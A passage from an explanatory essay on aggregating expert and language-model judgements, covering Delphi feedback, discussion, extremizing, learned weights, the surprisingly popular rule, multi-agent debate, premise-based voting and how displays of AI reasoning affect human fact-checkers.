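3. Each expert answers again, and is free to keep her first answer.
4. The facilitator repeats steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop moving, then takes the average or median of the last set.

Anonymity lets an expert change her mind without losing face, and stops her from deferring to the most senior person. Rowe and Wright think three rounds are generally enough. They cite one experiment in which answers improved up to the fourth round and another in which accuracy peaked at the third and then fell.

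A round can make individual experts more accurate without improving their average forecast. Suppose two experts say 60% and 90%, see each other's numbers, and both move to 75%. Their individual Brier scores improve on average, but the average of their forecasts was already 75%, so a supervisor who averages them has gained nothing. The panel gains only if the average moves towards the truth, for example because the expert who was further off moved more. Many experiments report individual accuracy, which tends to improve whenever people move towards the middle, so it is easy to overestimate what a round achieves.

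### Numbers and reasons as feedback

Panels don't seem to benefit from more detailed numbers. In *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970), two groups answered 20 general-knowledge questions and then revised their answers. Giving people individual percentiles worked no better than giving them the group's median and quartiles. Adding one relevant fact to the median and quartiles made the revised answers significantly more accurate, and people changed more of them. The researchers chose that fact, so it was presumably true. Experts' reasons may be wrong or irrelevant, so this result is closer to an upper limit on what exchanging reasons could do.

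In 1996, Rowe and Wright tested reasons that came from the panel itself. One condition gave people the group's means and medians, another gave them the reasons without any averages, and a third only asked them to answer again. Accuracy improved most among people who read the reasons. They changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. People in the other two conditions made larger changes, which did not tend to make them more accurate.

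That experiment can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of hiding the averages. Best (1974), whom Rowe and Wright cite, kept the averages in both conditions and still found some gain from adding reasons, which suggests that the reasons themselves helped. A later experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) was more favourable to numerical feedback than the 1996 one. According to Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, it found that either kind of feedback improved accuracy compared with none.

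Reasons can also reduce agreement. In *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, Meijering and Tobi (2016) ran a real Delphi exercise in which one group of experts received summary statistics and rationales and another received only rationales. The two groups changed their opinions by similar amounts. But on one of the questionnaire's two sections, agreement changed differently in the two groups, mainly because it fell among experts who saw only rationales. More experts dropped out of the group that received both, even though experts later said they would prefer to have both. Meijering and Tobi did not measure accuracy, so the fall in agreement could be bad, or it could be good if the experts had noticed real difficulties that a median would have hidden.

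### Who changes their mind, and towards what

These results are easier to reconcile if a Delphi round affects an expert in two separate ways, by showing her how many colleagues disagree with her and by showing her why. Either can change her mind, but only the reasons can give the panel evidence that its average didn't already reflect.

It often makes sense for an individual expert to move towards the majority. Suppose five experts judge a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If four say yes and one says no, the odds that the four are right are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, so the dissenter should think she is 77% likely to be wrong. Switching raises her own expected accuracy but not the panel's, because the majority verdict was already yes. It may also hide a useful sign of disagreement from the supervisor, because a unanimous panel looks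 surer than one split four to one.

Whether experts move towards the truth also depends on what they know. Rowe and Wright describe a 1971 experiment by Jolson and Rossow in which panels of computing staff and naval personnel estimated quantities. The panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on questions outside them. Presumably experts need to know a field to judge whether a colleague's answer deserves weight, and without that knowledge they have little to go on except how many people gave the answer.

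Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, argue that researchers should study individual changes of opinion and ask what makes a change an improvement. In their forecasting experiment, people changed their minds least often in medium-sized groups, but the amount of improvement did not depend on group size.

Evidence from public deliberation suggests that people respond more to how well a view is justified than to whether the argument is new. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two online events with 7,871 respondents, including control groups who only answered the surveys. Relative to the controls, taking part changed participants' ranking by strength of view on 97% of the questions in one event and 93% in the other. In a third event, with 617 people, groups moved towards views that members had voiced. They moved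 further when the speakers gave better justifications, but new arguments had no comparable effect.

An ideal reader, by contrast, would not be moved by repeated evidence, however well a colleague presented it. But these were matters of opinion with no right answers, and Goyal and colleagues did not vary the arguments experimentally, so the pattern is only a warning that people may count the same evidence twice when a colleague repeats it well.

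### How many reasons people can read

Each member of a panel of 19 has 18 other people's rationales to read. Belton, Wright and colleagues (2021), in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, tested whether this is too many. They recruited 252 people online to answer ten forecasting questions, and showed them answers and rationales that other people had written earlier, presented as if they came from a group of 7 to 19. Two-thirds of the answers shown always contradicted the participant's own.

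Participants rated the workload at a median of 53 out of 100, about the same as for ordinary computer tasks, and it did not rise significantly with group size. In groups of 19, people who saw varied rationales rated the workload about seven points higher than people who saw one argument for each side repeated in different words. Belton and colleagues found this difference in a follow-up comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

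The test was easier than a real panel would be. Even the varied version contained at most three different arguments for each side, and the rationales were short. Eighteen one-page memos could easily overload an expert, who may then skim them and follow the majority.

### Talking instead of writing

In a live discussion, people can question a reason and get an answer. This works best when someone can demonstrate the right answer. In one puzzle, Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and Linda looks at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Many people say there isn't enough information.

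Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) studied problems of this kind in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. Many people adopted the right answer after reading an argument for it, while hardly anyone adopted a wrong one. In groups, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when she wasn't the most confident. Listeners to the financial explanations were much worse at resisting wrong answers, perhaps because few of those explanations amounted to a proof. Similarly, colleagues should be better at judging a safety reviewer's claim when she can reproduce the fault in front of them than when she only has a bad feeling about a test log.

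Discussion can help with estimates too. Gürçay and colleagues asked students 16 questions, such as the height of the world's tallest building. Some students answered twice on their own. Others saw the estimates and confidence ratings of a group of 8 to 10 people, discussed the question in an online chat for 90 seconds, and answered again privately. The second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions after discussion and on none without it. On the building question, the median error fell from 2,093 feet to 948 among students paid for the group's accuracy.

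These are individual errors, so some of the improvement may come from people moving their estimates towards the middle. Also, no group saw the estimates without the chat. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested roughly that condition in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. Their participants made five successive estimates of quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland, with or without seeing other people's numbers. Seeing the numbers brought the estimates closer together and made people more confident, but did not make the group more accurate. This mainly harms whoever uses the panel, because a narrow range of confident answers looks like strong evidence.

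Organisers can keep some of the benefit of discussion, without letting one error spread to everybody, by having experts confer in small, separate groups. Navajas and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The participants answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual first answers. A panel of 20 could copy this design by splitting into four groups of five, but a panel of three is too small to split.

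Whether experts need to meet is less clear. Rowe and Wright compare Delphi with a similar procedure in which experts also hold a discussion between their private estimates. By their count, discussion did better in two studies and Delphi in one, while three showed no notable difference. Discussion may clarify the experts' reasons, but it also gives more weight to whoever speaks best.

### Four months of argument about extinction

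The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), shows that exchanging reasons can achieve little on a question that nobody can settle soon. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams, wrote rationales and read those of other teams. The organisers rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts.

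The table gives the median forecasts for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

After months of discussion, the experts still thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Two ideal reasoners with a common prior could not have ended up disagreeing like this. The participants probably started with very different views of how often predictions of doom come true, and a rationale about AI gives no reason to change those views. They also had little prospect of being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI differed from the others in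 their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones, so little that happens in the next few years would show which side was right.

Although the experts didn't converge, their rationales can still show a supervisor whether the two sides disagree about facts, which she could investigate, or about starting points, which more rounds are unlikely to change. An average of the two medians would hide this.

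### Panels of language models

Many developers now run several copies of a language model, let each read the others' responses, ask them all to answer again, and take a majority vote. They call this multi-agent debate, though the copies revise their own answers instead of arguing before a judge. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the benefit comes from the exchange and how much from the vote. They ran five copies of a model on seven sets of questions, with these average accuracies:

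| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best version of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, voting's advantage comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of this form of debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting stays about two points ahead even when arithmetic is excluded. So debate did not reliably beat voting, which takes much less computation.

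Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each copy's belief is a tally of points. Suppose every copy starts with 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, and therefore answers correctly 60% of the time. Each copy sees all five answers, including its own, and adds a point for each. On average three of the five are right, so the expected tally becomes 6 to 4, which is still 60%. Belief in the right answer may rise or fall in a particular debate, but its expected value stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

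Debate can even remove the advantage of voting. If five independent copies are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If debate led them all to adopt the answer of one copy chosen at random, each copy would be as accurate as before, but the majority vote would be right only 60% of the time.

The theorem's first main assumption is that each copy's belief equals the average belief of the copies it hears from, which is true of identical copies that all see each other. The second is that each copy updates by counting answers, whatever reasons come with them. Because the theorem treats every response as a bare verdict, it can't show that reasons are worthless. It is the panel's version of the accounting rule for a single reader. Equally accurate peers give a copy as many chances to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one, so switching helps only if the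 copies can tell right answers from wrong ones. Choi and colleagues found that the copies' average accuracy stayed almost flat over the rounds, which suggests that these models could not do this well.

### Replies to the neutrality result

Several papers from 2026 relax the second assumption. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let each copy state its confidence and give confident answers more weight. They prove that this raises the expected belief in the right answer, provided that confident answers are right more often. They also start the debate with five answers chosen for variety from a pool of ten, which raised the chance of including a right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

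With both changes, Llama's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions rose to 35.2%, against 29.0% for voting. But the copies had extra training to report and use confidence, and a control version trained only to pick the best answer scored 35.0%. On those questions, at least, the training seems to matter more than the confidence ratings. Where confidence ratings do help, the copies are sharing better verdicts, so the improvement is not evidence that sharing reasons helps.

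*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) comes closer to supporting the exchange of reasons. In its model, each copy has a private critique of the discussion as well as a tally of answers, and expected accuracy rises if training makes that critique favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi's theorem with one by Hu and colleagues (2025), in which debate can beat voting if someone offers a response that strongly fits the truth. In the experiments in *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate likewise helped more when at least one of the first proposals was right.

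### Answers against reasons, between models

Hao, Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback directly in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026). Five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. Where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions. The last column counts tokens, the pieces of text a model processes.

| Condition | Individual accuracy on disputed questions | Majority vote on all questions | Tokens per question |
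| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Thinking again alone | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasons | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

Reading reasons made individual copies more accurate, but the majority vote was no more accurate than when each copy reconsidered alone, and it cost 57% more. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading reasons corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

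Hao and colleagues also identified 487 cases in which a copy kept its answer when thinking alone and when seeing only other answers, but switched to a peer's answer after reading the reasons. The copy moved from wrong to right in 146 cases and from right to wrong in 166. Cases selected this way aren't typical, but they provide no evidence that reading the reasons made copies more likely to move towards the right answer than away from it.

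Other models show a similar pattern. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small models, including the Llama model from Choi's experiments. Debate beat a vote on the first answers by about one percentage point for two of them, and by a smaller, inconclusive margin for the third. But all copies of a model agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than after thinking alone for the same number of rounds. By the end of longer debates, three copies were equivalent to little more than one independent opinion.

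Models can produce a lively debate transcript without reconsidering their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), panels of current models discussed 50 questions of opinion under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in every configuration, at least 92% of their final choices matched their first ones. A supervisor could therefore mistake the arguing for careful scrutiny when it is mostly an effect of the prompt.

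She should therefore keep the first answers and use them to judge the panel's certainty. A second round makes more sense when the models hold different evidence, unlike copies answering the same exam question. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes a Delphi-style panel in which each forecasting model receives some shared and some private evidence, then reads the others' rationales. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), each forecaster is asked what evidence the others raised that it hadn't considered, and is told it need not change its forecast. Human panels could use the same two instructions.

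## Combining the panel's answers

Once the experts have given their final answers, the supervisor can combine the numbers alone, use the experts' reasons to weight the numbers, or use the reasons to reach a conclusion that none of the experts gave. The evidence so far favours trying the simple methods first. In the comparison that covers most of these methods, an arithmetic correction to the average improved the forecasts about four times as much as having a model read the forecasters' reasoning and look up the disputed facts.

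### Averaging and extremizing

Suppose five reviewers, all starting from 50%, put the probability that a system is unsafe at 60%, 70%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Common ways of combining these numbers give very different answers:

| Method | Combined probability |
| --- | --- |
| Median | 70% |
| Mean | 74% |
| Mean of the log-odds | 76% |
| Mean of the log-odds, multiplied by 1.73 | 88% |
| Sum of the log-odds | 99.7% |

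Adding the reviewers' log-odds is right if each reviewer has separate evidence. Averaging them makes sense if the reviewers all have the same evidence and differ only through random error. Most panels are somewhere in between, so the supervisor can extremize, which means averaging the log-odds and multiplying the result by a factor d. With five reviewers, setting d to 1 gives the average and setting it to 5 gives the sum.

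Under the earlier model of overlapping evidence, the best factor d for t experts who share a fraction ρ of their evidence is t/(1 + (t − 1)ρ). For five experts who share half of their evidence, d is 1.67, which would give 87% for this panel.

Random error, like overlap, is a reason to extremize. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that the probability scale is compressed at its ends. If the right answer is 95%, a careless forecaster can be 30 points too low but only 5 points too high, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median doesn't have this problem. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, give figures that fit this explanation. In a survey of the public with about 49 answers per question, the mean had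 a Brier score of 0.159 and the median 0.145. For superforecasters, who presumably make fewer random errors, the scores were 0.112 and 0.111.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derived a pooling formula with a single parameter and applied it to forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, is more sceptical of extremizing, because someone has to choose the factor, and a value that suits one set of questions may not suit the next. When Alur and colleagues rescaled their averaged forecasts with a fixed factor of √3 (about 1.73), the Brier score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A correction fitted to a different set of questions improved it only to 0.1104, just over half the gain.

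The result of extremizing also depends on the starting point. The two experts from earlier both started at 10% and reported 25% and 18%, though their combined evidence supported 40%. Pushing their average away from 50% gives just under 10%, which is worse than not extremizing. If the supervisor instead multiplies their average shift from the 10% starting point by 1.73, she gets 34%. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) prove that, when experts' evidence has diminishing returns, averaging forecasts and moving the average away from the prior by a constant factor gives a substantially better worst-case guarantee than any method that ignores the prior. Alur and colleagues take their √3 from this work but apply it to log-odds and push away from 50%, so the guarantee may not apply to their method.

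Extremizing also makes the estimate less accurate when the experts have less separate evidence than the supervisor thinks. If the three safety reviewers at 80% all relied on one test, a factor of 1.73 turns a correct 80% into 92% and raises the expected Brier score from 0.160 to 0.174. If they found three separate faults, the correct figure is 98.5%, so the same factor is too small. The supervisor could use a list of the tests each reviewer used to choose the factor. This may be the easiest way to use reasons in aggregation, since nobody has to judge whether the reasons are any good.

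### Weights learned from past answers

A supervisor with a record of questions whose answers are now known can also give each expert a separate weight. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asking whether two weaker forecasters could together match a stronger one. They arranged 70 forecasters in 16 overlapping groups, so that all the members of a group had answered the same questions, and formed 1,121 pairs that left out the best forecaster in each group. For each pair, they fitted the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

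| Method | Pairs that matched or beat the group's best forecaster | Pairs that did at least as well as both members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mean | 6% | 66% |
| Weighted mean | 28% | 96% |
| Mean of the log-odds | 5% | 61% |
| Weighted sum of the log-odds | 7% | 91% |

Peng and colleagues emphasise that 11 of the 16 groups contained at least one pair that matched or beat the best forecaster. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a group had about 70 pairs on average and Peng and colleagues used the test results to identify the successful ones. The 28% is more relevant to a supervisor who has to choose a pair in advance. The weights also don't have to add up to 1, so they can correct for forecasters who generally aim too high or too low, but the paper reports that such corrections to individual forecasters don't generally explain the gains.

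Adding more forecasters helped little. With three per pool, 12 of the 16 groups contained a successful pool, but with four or five the number returned to 11.

A weaker source can be worth including if it makes different mistakes. On 1,610 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A mixture that gave the system about one-third of the weight scored 0.106. The supervisor didn't need explanations from either source, but did need questions with known answers to find the weights.

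### Asking experts to predict each other

When there is no such record, experts can predict how common each answer will be among their colleagues instead of explaining their own. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than the panel predicted.

Suppose ten reviewers vote on a release. Six vote "safe" because the system passed the standard test, and they expect 90% of the panel to agree. The other four found a fault that is easy to miss. They vote "unsafe", but they know that most colleagues will have seen only the standard test, so they expect 70% of the panel to vote "safe". On average, the panel predicts that 18% will vote "unsafe". Because 40% do, the rule chooses "unsafe", even though the majority voted "safe".

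The rule works because people with extra information can guess what people without it will think, while those without it find it much harder to guess what the informed will think. Its weakness is that four reviewers who had all heard the same false rumour of a fault could produce exactly the same numbers as four who knew of a real one. If the reviewers had to state their reasons, the supervisor could check whether the fault exists.

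Palley and Soll (2019) developed a similar idea for estimates of quantities. For example, many experts might estimate how many months a repair will take. They have all read the same report, which suggests 4 months, and each has also run a private test. Each test is as reliable as the report, and the tests average 8 months. Each expert gives equal weight to the report and her own test, so the average estimate is 6. She expects her colleagues' tests to average the same as her own estimate, so she predicts that their answers will average halfway between the report's figure and her estimate. The average of these predictions is 5.

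The gap between 6 and 5 shows that shared evidence is pulling the estimates down. Moving the average away from the predictions by the same amount gives 7. With many experts, the best estimate is close to 8, because the errors in the private tests largely cancel and the report is only one more piece of evidence. The adjustment therefore gives the supervisor part of what she would have learned from reading everyone's sources.

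Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, applied second-order information to language models. They didn't ask the models to predict each other. Instead, they measured how often each pair of models agreed across many questions, which requires no right answers. In their setting, the surprisingly popular rule does worse than a majority vote. They simulated four models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on questions with two options:

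| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Surprisingly popular answer | 79.9% |
| Majority vote | 85.1% |
| Best single model | 90.3% |
| Ai and colleagues' inverted version of the rule | 90.5% |
| Ideal weights | 91.4% |

Ai and colleagues attribute this to language models having weaker shared biases than human crowds. But their theorem assumes that the models' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. This rules out the shared misleading evidence that Prelec's rule is designed to correct for, so the theorem can't show that real models lack such evidence.

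The ideal weight for a two-option question is the log-odds of a model's accuracy. That is 2.20 for the 90% model and 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39 for the others, so the best model's answer wins unless all three others vote against it. Ai and colleagues estimated the accuracies from the pattern of agreement among the models and used them as weights. With four fairly strong models on a broad exam, accuracy rose from 89.3% for a majority vote to 90.4%, though the best single model scored 91.0%. On questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, accuracy rose more, from 17.2% to 24.8%, but the panel was still usually wrong.

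### Using reasons to set the weights

A supervisor can give more weight to experts who reason well while ignoring what they say about the question. Researchers on the repliCATS project, which asks groups of experts to predict whether published findings will hold up when other scientists repeat the study, tried weighting people by how many different reasons they gave. If one reviewer says 60% and gives one reason, and another says 90% and gives three, the weighted average is 82.5% instead of 75%. The researchers tried many other weights, including some based on how much people changed their estimates. Most of the rules beat the plain mean and the median, but most performed about equally well, so counting reasons has no clear advantage over weights based only on the experts' estimates.

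Shinitzky and colleagues (2024) tried to predict whether a forecast would prove right from the forecast and its rationale. The most useful predictors were how extreme the probability was and how far it lay from the group's consensus, followed by the language of the rationale. Weighting each forecast by its predicted chance of being right made the combined forecast more accurate than weighting by confidence alone, though much of that gain may come from the probabilities rather than the rationales.

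There are good reasons to expect little from the text of the explanations. Giving richer explanations more weight would have helped in the financial experiment, but experts who know that longer lists earn more influence can write longer lists. Counting reasons also ignores overlap, so three reviewers who list the same four reasons would each get a high weight, even though the panel has only four reasons in total. Finally, a weighted average of three reports of 80% is always 80%, so no choice of weights can produce 98.5%.

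### A supervisor model that reads the reasoning

Language models make it practical to read every rationale in full. Alur and colleagues had ten copies of a forecasting agent work on each question separately, searching the news and writing out their reasoning. They then compared several ways of combining the ten forecasts on the same 498 questions. Their default model was o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, so newer models may do better.

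| Method | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| One forecast chosen at random | 0.1182 or 0.1199 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reasons over the ten and gives its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Mean of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of the ten | 0.1138 |
| A model searches for facts to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Mean of the ten, rescaled | 0.1076 |

Trying to pick the best forecast was hardly better than choosing at random, and asking a model to weigh the ten was worse than averaging them. Alur and colleagues examined the supervisor models' reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. An unusual forecast often comes with an unusual argument, which may be why it gets more attention than nine similar ones.

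The version that beat the mean had the narrower task of reading the agents' reasoning, identifying where they disagreed, and searching for facts that could settle those disagreements, such as how often similar events had happened before. It then gave a new forecast and rated its confidence that the change was in the right direction. The system used the new forecast only when that confidence was high and otherwise kept the mean.

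This is the best evidence here that reading reasons can improve on an average, but it is weak. The improvement over the mean was 0.0015. The two scores for a single random forecast differ by 0.0017, although they describe the same baseline on the same questions, so rerunning the random parts of the system can apparently shift a score by that much, at least for single forecasts. The experiment also didn't include a supervisor that could search but was given only the ten probabilities, so some or all of the gain may come from the extra searching. Alur and colleagues don't print the prompts for any of the three supervisors, so it is also unclear how much of the reasoning the two less successful ones were given.

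Rescaling the mean gained 0.0064 and required no reading. Alur and colleagues think it works because language models hedge. In one example, a model calculated that a swimming record had a 0.13% chance of falling in any given week, which implies a chance of more than 99% that it would survive the next 30 days, but the model reported 97%. Some caution was sensible because the Paris Olympics fell within those 30 days, but Alur and colleagues found the same hedging across many questions. The models' hedging can't be the whole explanation, because the best factor for the human superforecasters was 1.72, almost the same as the one used for the models.

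The supervisor's contribution is even harder to judge because Alur and colleagues give the same figure, 0.1076, for the rescaled mean and for the complete system, which includes both rescaling and the supervisor. If both figures are correct, the supervisor added nothing once the forecasts had been rescaled. But rescaling pushes a forecast on the wrong side of 50% further from the truth. Moving it to the right side takes new evidence or a better reading of the old evidence, which a supervisor can provide.

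### Judging the evidence one item at a time

If models overreact to striking arguments when they read everything together, one remedy is to show them one piece of evidence at a time. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, tested a procedure that does this:

1. A model estimates how likely each answer is before it has seen any evidence, or a program calculates this from historical data.
2. In separate conversations, the model reads each item of evidence and rates how strongly it supports each answer. It also labels the item's original source.
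3. A program groups items that come from the same source and keeps one from each group.
4. The program combines the starting probabilities with the remaining ratings by Bayes' rule.

The model itself never produces an overall forecast. Like the ideal reader described earlier, the procedure ignores repeats of the same evidence. It also lets a supervisor delete an item and see exactly how much the forecast changes, which she can't do with free text.

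Chen and colleagues gave the same evidence to a model that read everything at once, and ran further tests on a subset of the questions with parts of the procedure removed:

| Method | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Everything at once | 0.269 |
| Everything at once, with the same starting probabilities | 0.251 |
| Linear pool, which averages probabilities | 0.239 |
| Item by item, without grouping by source | 0.230 |
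| Item by item, full procedure | 0.206 |
| Item by item, without the starting probabilities | 0.281 |

Grouping by source improved the score by 0.024, more than a third of the full procedure's advantage over reading everything at once. This is direct evidence that knowing about overlap can matter in practice, at least when the evidence is web pages that often repeat each other. In the last row, where the model had no sensible starting point, judging each item carefully gave worse forecasts than reading everything at once.

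Of the five models that Chen and colleagues tested, three had clearly better Brier scores with the procedure and two had the same or slightly worse ones. The procedure also used about twice as much text as a single reading. They tested it on documents, not on experts' rationales. An expert's memo often mixes several pieces of evidence with her opinion of them, so someone would first have to separate the pieces of evidence and trace each to its source.

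### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

If the experts agree on which questions decide the matter, the supervisor can pool their answers to those questions instead of their verdicts. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose a system is unsafe only if it can carry out a forbidden task and the release version has no filter that stops it. Three reviewers vote as follows:

| Reviewer | Can it do the task? | Is there no filter? | Is it unsafe? |
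| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's judgements are consistent, but the panel's are not, because the panel would stop the release if it voted on the premises and allow it if it voted on the conclusion.

If each reviewer is right about each premise 70% of the time and all errors are independent, a majority of three is right about any one premise 78% of the time. The next table shows how often each method reaches the right conclusion under these assumptions.

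| The truth | Voting on the premises | Voting on the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both premises true, so unsafe | 61% | 49% |
| One premise true, so safe | 83% | 89% |
| Neither premise true, so safe | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the premises catches more unsafe systems than voting on the conclusion, but it also raises more false alarms. If each premise is equally likely to be true or false, the two methods are almost equally accurate, at 80.7% for voting on the premises and 80.9% for voting on the conclusion. When reviewers are right about each premise 80% of the time, voting on the premises is more accurate, at 90.1% compared with 89.1%. When they are right 60% of the time, voting on the conclusion is more accurate, at 73.4% compared with 71.0%.

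Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) studied the general problem and concluded that voting on the premises is always better at reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons. If only the conclusion matters, voting on the premises is still better in most cases, but voting on the conclusion is sometimes better, as it is for this small panel of weak reviewers.

Voting on the premises has a bigger advantage in larger panels, especially when the system is unsafe. A reviewer recognises an unsafe system only if she gets both premises right. If she is right about each premise 70% of the time, she gets both right 49% of the time. Because this is less than half, adding reviewers makes a majority vote on the conclusion more likely to miss the danger. With 11 reviewers, voting on the premises catches 85% of unsafe systems, and voting on the conclusion catches about 47%. Adding reviewers would help the vote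 on the conclusion only if they were right about each premise at least 71% of the time.

Asking for probabilities instead of votes makes the conflict less severe. Suppose the three reviewers give 90% where they voted yes and 20% where they voted no, and the premises are independent. Averaging the reviewers' probabilities for each premise and multiplying the averages gives a 44% chance that the system is unsafe. Averaging the reviewers' own conclusions gives 39%. A supervisor would probably treat those two numbers the same way, whereas the two methods gave opposite answers when applied to votes.

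Pooling by premise also suits a panel that has divided the work. In the earlier example of the filter and the attack, both verdicts were 50%, but each reviewer could have settled one premise with certainty. But the panel must first agree on the list of premises and how they lead to the conclusion. The form should also let reviewers add premises for the others to judge, so that a reviewer who thinks the system is unsafe for a reason that isn't on the list can say so.

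## Showing an AI system's reasons to the person who supervises it

A supervisor whose only adviser is an AI system can't average several experts' answers, so she has to decide whether to accept the one she gets. What she sees on her screen affects how well she does this. Researchers at Google DeepMind compared four displays: the system's answer alone, the answer with a confidence score, the answer with an explanation, and the evidence the system found, without its answer. Only the last made people significantly more accurate overall.

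Earlier researchers had hoped that a person with an AI adviser would outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, a result they call complementary performance. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found this on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. But *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also outperformed both, so the explanations may have added nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed many such experiments and found that people and AI together often do worse than one of them alone. Gains were more likely on tasks where people outperform the AI.

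### Ten versions of a fact-check

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. The researchers treated the majority view of three trained fact-checkers as the truth for each of the 1,918 sentences. The adviser was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, with extra training in fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

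The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual workers judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3% of the time. An organisation would probably want people to review these cases, so Jain and colleagues used them to compare displays.

The researchers divided a new round of workers into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and the last saw two outputs supporting opposite verdicts. Each person rated about 36 sentences. The table shows individual accuracy for three of the groups.

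| What the workers saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Jain and colleagues don't print the 45%, but it follows from the other figures in its row. One of their captions gives 69.3% for the group without help, but the split figures fit 67.3% instead.

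Quotations without a verdict raised accuracy by 6 points (95% interval roughly 1 to 11 points, converted from the paper's statistical estimates). Workers who saw everything did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. The interval for the loss was roughly 10 to 27 points.

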